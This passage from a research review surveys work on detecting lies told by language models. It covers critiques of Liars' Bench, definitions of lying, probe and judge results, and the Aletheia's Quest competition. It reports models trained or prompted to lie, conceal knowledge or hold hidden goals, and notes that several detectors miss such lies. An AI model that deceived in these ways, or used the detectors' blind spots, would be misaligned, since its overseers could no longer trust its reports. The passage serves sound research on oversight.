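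Training is not the cause in every case either. The team also gave an ordinary Qwen model a prompt describing the gender secret. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored at about chance, so they apparently cannot detect this kind of lie whether it comes from training or a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training is a more likely explanation for its drop.

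Cooney and colleagues also question whether earlier model organisms were lying. Like the model trained to call the sky green, they may have come to believe what they say, or they may have learned a reflex. If so, their statements are mislabeled as lies, and a detector's results on them reveal little about lie detection. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence in most of them of the belief that lying requires.

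Two of these families include models from *Liars' Bench*. For the soft trigger, *Liars' Bench* used test phrases absent from training to rule out simple memorisation. Cooney and colleagues reply that a model could still have learned a reflex to phrases with similar meanings. For the gender secret, *Liars' Bench* checked that the model's belief affected its other answers, and Cooney and colleagues consider this stronger evidence. They then set tasks that make the belief relevant without asking about it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender.

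On these tasks, the *Liars' Bench* model trained to believe that the user is male assumed a male user 49% of the time. Cooney and colleagues' own models assumed the trained gender in 60% of cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6. Rates below 100% are to be expected, because a model can answer many of the questions without using the belief. But some of the 49% may reflect a default towards male forms rather than the training. Another team's original gender-secret model, trained to believe that the user is female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time.

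Cooney and colleagues also criticised the harm-pressure choice data, which uses ordinary models and multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. They asked a model trained to answer without refusing whether it agreed with the answers marked correct. For Llama, it disagreed with the marked answer in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. They suspect that roughly a third of the underlying question set has faulty answers, though they are unsure how much this affects results. The checking model can also be wrong, as the team disagreed with it when it flagged a label in Wang and colleagues' version of the data as incorrect.

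These objections affect some parts of *Liars' Bench* more than others. Doubts about trained beliefs do not apply to instructed deception, where an unmodified model gives a false answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The exact scores on the soft-trigger, gender-secret and harm-pressure settings are less reliable. The general finding of poor transfer has held up better, because Hopkins and colleagues also found it with different data, and Cooney and colleagues found it with model organisms whose beliefs they had checked more closely.

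However, researchers can show that a model believes the opposite of what it says only if they already have a way to expose the lie. Any test set with verified labels therefore leaves out lies that nobody can yet detect in any setting, and these may be the most important ones. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity in their own work and thank Kretschmar and Laurito, among others, for discussions and feedback.

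### What should count as a lie?

EleutherAI objects that the *Liars' Bench* definition covers statements that most people would not call lies. In one example from the benchmark, a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The benchmark labels this a lie because the last sentence is false and the model apparently knows it, but the reply as a whole would not mislead anyone. Sarcasm raises the same problem, as when someone standing in heavy rain praises the weather. EleutherAI contrasts the benchmark's definition with the traditional philosophical one, which also requires that the speaker intend the listener to believe the false statement.

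Cadenza Labs' terminology is confusing because its call for datasets defines lying without referring to deception, yet the label column is named "deceptive".

Wang and colleagues give the fullest defence of leaving intent out of the definition. They argue that the definition covers exactly those false statements whose falsehood one could, in principle, detect with access only to the model that made them. This would matter most for models that know more than their overseers. Nobody could check every answer against the facts, but a detector might still show that the model doesn't believe its own answer. Developers can ignore the detector's warnings where they expect false statements, as in fiction.

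This is a good reason to use the definition in a benchmark, as is the simpler labelling. The drawback is that a high score on examples like the Ankara one may show only that a detector can spot when a model says its own statement is false.

Researchers who leave intent out of their definition of lying also disagree about whether the model must be aware that it is lying. Wang and colleagues count a statement as a lie if the model generally knows better, even if it is confused at the time. Cooney and colleagues read *Liars' Bench* as likewise requiring only that the model hold the contrary belief in some context. They themselves would require the model to know that it is lying when it makes the statement, since otherwise its activations may contain no sign of lying to detect. Wang and colleagues suggest that a detector could instead prompt the model to reconsider the statement. The definition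 therefore affects which detection methods get a fair test, because a probe on the original reply depends much more on awareness at that moment than a follow-up question does.

Other forms of deception fall outside the definition. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of a witness named Bronston. Asked whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, he replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true but falsely implied that he had never had a personal account there.

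Berger tested whether three small models could do something similar. Each received 97 questions with three possible answers: an honest one, a lie, and one that was misleading but not false. When told to deceive without lying, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 50 times, and 74 times after seeing two examples. Llama-3.1-8B went from 34 to 67. Mistral-7B went from 16 to 22, both below the about 32 expected from random choice.

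Berger then trained probes on true and false statements, presented either alone or as answers in a short dialogue, and measured how often they flagged each type of answer:

| Model | Training data | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statements alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
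| Gemma-2-9B | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Statements alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on single statements missed about half of the misleading answers. Those trained on dialogues caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms. The Mistral result means little, though, because that probe was only 61% accurate on ordinary true and false statements. The probes also flagged misleading answers far more often than honest ones, even though neither kind was false, so they may be responding partly to something other than falsehood, such as an answer that doesn't fit the question.

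The experiment provides limited evidence about deception in practice because the models were told to deceive and chose from prepared answers, some of which were closer to irrelevant than misleading. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the "misleading" option was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Berger accepts that the models may have been following cues without any strategy.

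The experiment limits what a good score on the benchmark could establish, but it doesn't contradict *Liars' Bench*, which tests the detection of lies, not of deception in general. EleutherAI raises a related concern that, in long tasks, a model could give a distorted report by leaving things out, without making any clearly false claim.

Requiring intent would exclude the Ankara example but would not cover Bronston's answer, which contains no false statement. Berger's proposal might do both. It would use probes to compare what a model represents as true with what it represents the listener as believing, and would flag statements that the model predicts will create a false belief. Berger has not built such a detector, and testing one would require reliable labels for what a model predicts its listener will believe. These are probably harder to obtain than labels for the model's own beliefs.

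## Aletheia's Quest: a public competition in lie detection

Aletheia's Quest was a public competition to find out which methods best detect lies and how much access to a model's internals improves them. This matters for outside auditors, who can usually question a model but often cannot read its activations. Cadenza Labs ran the competition with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service at Northeastern University that lets researchers inspect large models remotely. Kretschmar and Laurito were the scientific leads, and Schmidt Sciences and Amazon Web Services supported the project. It is unclear from the two leads' biographies which of them designed what.

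### Design and rules

The teams that created the lies were separate from those that built the detectors. On 9 March 2026, Cadenza Labs and its partners invited proposals for new datasets of on-policy lies that would be hard for existing detectors to catch. They offered each selected team a $10,000 stipend and up to $2,000 for computing, plus $15,000 if it delivered a dataset that met an agreed specification. Nine teams produced datasets. If each received the full amount, the total would be $243,000, nearly five times the $50,000 prize pool for the detectors. The dataset teams had to hand over any models they had trained to lie and keep their data private until the competition ended.

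The detection stage opened on 29 June, with a planned deadline of 26 July. Entrants had to build one general detector instead of a separate one for each dataset. The detectors scored statements from suspect models, which had between 27 billion and 120 billion parameters and came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super families. Some were ordinary models, and others had extra training that changed how they lied, such as a version of Gemma that claimed Somalia was a type of pasta.

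The competition had a black-box and a white-box track. Only white-box detectors could access the suspect model's internals, including the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. Detectors in both tracks could use a smaller "trusted" model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. They had no internet access and at most 30 minutes for a dataset of 400 transcripts, an average of 4.5 seconds per transcript.

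During the competition, teams could see their scores on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, but not the data itself. The final ranking used other datasets, which the organisers kept hidden. The public leaderboard used balanced accuracy for the first three weeks and AUROC after that. Cadenza Labs had said before the competition opened that average AUROC would decide the final ranking, so the change made the two metrics match. Teams' leaderboard scores also no longer depended on choosing a good threshold. The organisers' simplest detector, a judge that read the transcript, had a balanced accuracy of 0.821 on Iris but an AUROC of 0.961.

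### Scores on the validation data

The fullest account of the results comes from EleutherAI, which led both tracks for most of the competition. Two of its researchers used many coding agents in parallel to build and test about 290 versions of their detectors.

Their best black-box detector ran the judge four times on each transcript. First, the judge received the conversation without the suspect model's final reply and answered the user's question itself. It then rewrote the actual reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out any hedging or role-play. In the last two runs, it classified the reply as honest or deceptive. These runs differed only in the order of the two options, to cancel any bias toward either position. They instructed the judge to call a reply deceptive if even one confident claim was false.

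This procedure is largely fact-checking. It works as lie detection if the suspect model knows the facts it misstates, but it would also flag an honest mistake. EleutherAI itself questions whether the method is lie detection, since a model could hold a belief that never shows in the conversation.

The team's white-box entry combined the same detector's score with a second score, weighted equally. For the second score, the team showed the suspect model its own conversation, presented as a case to audit, and asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest. They then compared the model's probabilities for "no" and "yes". The team also used the simple linear probe described earlier, but only when the transcript included tool use and the judge had found no factual claim to check.

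The table gives the AUROC for each dataset, averaged over the three model families. The last two rows are the team's entries, and the others are the organisers' baselines. The baseline labelled "dyl" is apparently the Did-You-Lie probe from Cooney and colleagues.

| Method | Track | Iris | Notus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the transcript | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Unrelated questions | Black-box | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
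| Suspect model evaluates itself | Black-box | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.513 |
| Probe on averaged activations | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | White-box | 0.740 | 0.523 | 0.632 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | White-box | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.565 |
| Four-step judge | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| Four-step judge with internal signals | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

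The judge did best overall among the baselines, but only because of its results on Iris. On Notus, its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.61, depending on the model family, and the probes were also not much better than chance. The four-step judge made its large gain on Notus.

On the final day another team, SAIN Groningen, overtook both entries, scoring about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track. Its method took around 15 minutes, using extensive prompting and only one pass through a fine-tuned model.

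### How much did the internals add?

For both teams, the white-box entry scored about 0.02 higher than the black-box one. This is a poor estimate of how much internal access helps, partly because scores of 0.93 or 0.95 leave little room for improvement. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. The two EleutherAI entries differed by 0.058 in balanced accuracy, three times as much.

The white-box entry was also mostly a black-box method. On Notus, the added signals raised AUROC from 0.872 to 0.932 for Qwen and from 0.859 to 0.871 for Gemma, but lowered it from 0.923 to 0.905 for Nemotron. One would expect this pattern if most of the improvement came from the suspect model's judgement of itself. The team had found that Qwen was good at judging its own conversations as if another model had produced them, and that this did not work for Gemma or Nemotron.

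The rules also allowed a white-box entry to ignore the suspect model's internals. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* instead probes the trusted judge's activations while the judge reads the conversation. It might detect lies well, but its score would not show how useful it is to look inside the model that may be lying. EleutherAI suspects that most of the strong white-box entries were, like its own, black-box methods with some internal signal added.

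The team relied so little on probes because its probes had failed to transfer. It trained more than ten, and most did well on the development data but fell towards chance on the leaderboard. The development data was mostly short factual falsehoods, such as that hydrogen has an atomic number of 2. After the competition, the team ran the five probes it still had on a wider collection of tests. Each worked very well on at least one dataset, but on at least one other it gave honest statements significantly higher lie scores than lies. The organisers' baselines were just as erratic. On Iris, the follow-up probe scored 0.989 for Qwen but 0.479 for Nemotron.

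EleutherAI thinks that probes pick up real signals of lying in particular settings, but that the meaning of those signals changes with context. It suggests using several narrow probes, such as one for factual inaccuracy and another for a change of mind partway through a task. The team has not yet shown that this works.

Another option is to train probes on broader data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a probe trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, most of them not written by the model under test. On the seven models with hidden goals from Cooney and colleagues, its median AUROC was 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The two figures come from different questions and sets of honest answers, so the tests may account for part of the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude that probes in general fail because small ones do.

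### The test with identical replies

EleutherAI also investigated why black-box judges did so well. If a model says only "I don't know", the reply contains no clue to whether it is lying, but a judge may be able to guess from the question.

The team asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that the model always answered correctly and 60 that it always answered incorrectly. The team then attached the same apologetic "I don't know" to all 120 questions. This reply counts as a lie for the questions the model had answered correctly and as honest for the others. A detector that used only the reply would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but three judges from different model families scored between 0.66 and 0.76.

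The judges were probably using their own knowledge to estimate Gemma's. When the team removed the replies and asked Qwen 3.5 9B whether it knew each answer, its responses predicted the labels about as well as the judges had. Whether Qwen could answer the questions correctly was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the judge can answer 40 of the 60 questions that Gemma knows, but only 2 of the 60 that it doesn't, and calls "I don't know" a lie whenever it can answer the question itself. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs of a lie and an honest reply:

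| Outcome | Number of pairs | Contribution to AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lie scores higher | 40 × 58 = 2,320 | 2,320 |
| Tie | 40 × 2 + 20 × 58 = 1,240 | 620 |
| Honest reply scores higher | 20 × 2 = 40 | 0 |

The AUROC is 2,940 / 3,600, or about 0.82, even though the judge has learned nothing from the reply.

Further checks support the explanation. When questions were grouped by whether the judge could answer them, its ability to tell lies from honest replies within a group was indistinguishable from chance. The judges also performed at chance on the model's denials about itself, where there was no outside fact to check. On the trivia questions, when one model couldn't answer, the other failed about 96% of the time, compared with a usual failure rate of about 23%.

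The experiment probably exaggerates how well the shortcut works in practice, because the team kept only questions that Gemma always got right or always got wrong, which made the two groups easier to tell apart. The shortcut should also fail if a developer has trained a secret into the suspect model or removed some of its knowledge. Still, the experiment changes how one should read the validation scores, because a judge can score well without any evidence of what the suspect model believes, as long as the lies concern facts that both models know.

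Testing whether access to a model's internals helps therefore requires lies that a judge cannot check against its own knowledge. The knowledge-report setting in *Liars' Bench*, where a model falsely denies knowing an answer, nearly meets this requirement. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge was the strongest detector on the benchmark overall but could not detect these denials.

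Al Zami and colleagues tried to detect them from activations. They had each model give the same denial after questions it could answer and after questions that nobody could, such as private details about real places. The difference between the two sets of average activations gave them a "knowledge direction". They then tested it on replies from the benchmark that used identical or nearly identical words, so that the wording could not reveal the lie. As a comparison, they scored the same replies along 1,000 random directions and noted the value that only 2.5% of them exceeded:

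| Model | Lies / honest replies | Knowledge direction | Exceeded by 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78 / 112 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 494 / 729 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 435 / 128 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 34 / 85 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The results for Llama and Mistral suggest that activations can reveal something about a model's knowledge that a judge would miss. They don't prove it, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and the direction may partly reflect how those questions differ. The effect is small for Qwen and absent for Gemma, although Gemma's sample is too small to be conclusive.

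*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence that internal access helps with lie detection. The experiment used Gemma-2-9B, prompted to conceal what it knew. As the model gave its wrong answers with more confidence, the score of a detector based on its output probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while that of one based on its activations stayed near 0.95. This covers only one model and one kind of concealment. The weaker detector was also quite unlike the competition's judges, because it used the suspect model's output probabilities, which Aletheia's Quest would have counted as white-box access.

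### Criticisms from a participant

EleutherAI calls the competition excellent and enjoyable, but it criticises the validation data and the way the event ran. It mainly objects to the data because Iris was too easy; the organisers' own judge had almost solved it by the measure that ultimately counted. By the second week, the team had reached 0.985 on Iris and 0.871 on Notus. After that, differences of a few thousandths on the leaderboard were a poor guide to how a detector would cope with new lies. The team then built its own collection of 28 kinds of test, with 6,168 examples.

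It also describes the lies as too limited. Most lies in the development data were claims that anyone with the relevant knowledge could check. In a long research task, the suspect model might instead lie about how it weighed the evidence, and a weaker judge may be unable to assess this.

Thirty teams registered, but only three submitted anything in the first week, and only 19 had by the end. One early entry, from team yy, had a balanced accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for EleutherAI at that point. The organisers later disqualified it for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. By then, the runner-up had already decided to concentrate on black-box methods because of yy's entry, which may partly explain why the runner-up's white-box entry used so little internal information.

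Teams had little contact with each other. About 50 people were usually online in the competition's chat channel, but most of the activity was individual questions to the organisers. EleutherAI suggests two-week rounds, with the winners of each round disclosing their methods so that others can combine them. It found a short conversation with SAIN after the competition more useful than its previous two weeks of work. These complaints come from a single team, and others may have experienced the event differently. The organisers do not appear to have replied publicly.

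### Results on the hidden datasets

The final test used ten hidden datasets and was much harder than the validation data. Al Zami and colleagues recalculated the published scores over the eight datasets that they could also use for their own detectors. The leading white-box entry averaged 0.868, about 0.10 below SAIN's final white-box score on the leaderboard. That entry prompts the suspect model to judge its own transcript and scores the answer, a method that resembles the self-evaluation step in EleutherAI's entry. Black-box detectors could also question the suspect model, so the method's success may not depend on access to activations.

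Some of the hidden datasets were still easy, and the best entry on one reached 0.992. The hardest was based on Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which some players hide their identities. No white-box entry scored above 0.610 on it, while 2.5% of random directions through the activations scored above 0.625. Lies in the game presumably concern who is on which side, so general knowledge would do little to help a judge. The result supports the worry that validation scores depended heavily on fact-checking.

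Simple probes did better on the hidden data than on the validation data. Al Zami and colleagues trained a standard linear probe on statements made under honest and deceptive instructions. It averaged 0.784, which would have put it fifth among the 30 published entries. Its lowest score, on the party game, was 0.505, just above chance. But some random directions scored high here too. On each of the other seven datasets, 2.5% of random directions scored above a threshold that ranged from 0.727 to 0.859, probably because the lies and honest answers also differed in topic or wording. The probe clearly beat this threshold on only three of the seven.

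Their own main detector combined the knowledge direction with one learned from honest and deceptive role-play. It ranked lower, in 16th place, with an average score of 0.657. On the Echoblast dataset it scored 0.189, far worse than guessing. Keeping the suspect models' written reasoning in the transcript raised the average to 0.758, so the result also depended on how much of the text the detector processed.

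The white-box results are harder to interpret because of a technical problem. Many of the suspect models consisted of an ordinary model and an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to make it lie. The organisers corrected their starter code on 22 July, a few days before the planned deadline, but Al Zami and colleagues say it is not known whether the official white-box runs on the Qwen models applied the adapters. If they didn't, the detectors used the ordinary model's activations on a transcript produced by the lying model. The results would then tend to understate the value of internal access for lies that came from the adapter's training.

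Al Zami and colleagues give no black-box scores for the hidden datasets, so readers cannot tell from their figures how much the white-box track gained there. The organisers planned to present awards at an invitation-only event in Boston on 25 August and promised a competition report with the dataset teams as co-authors. Al Zami and colleagues, writing in November, cite the competition's website and results page but no report.
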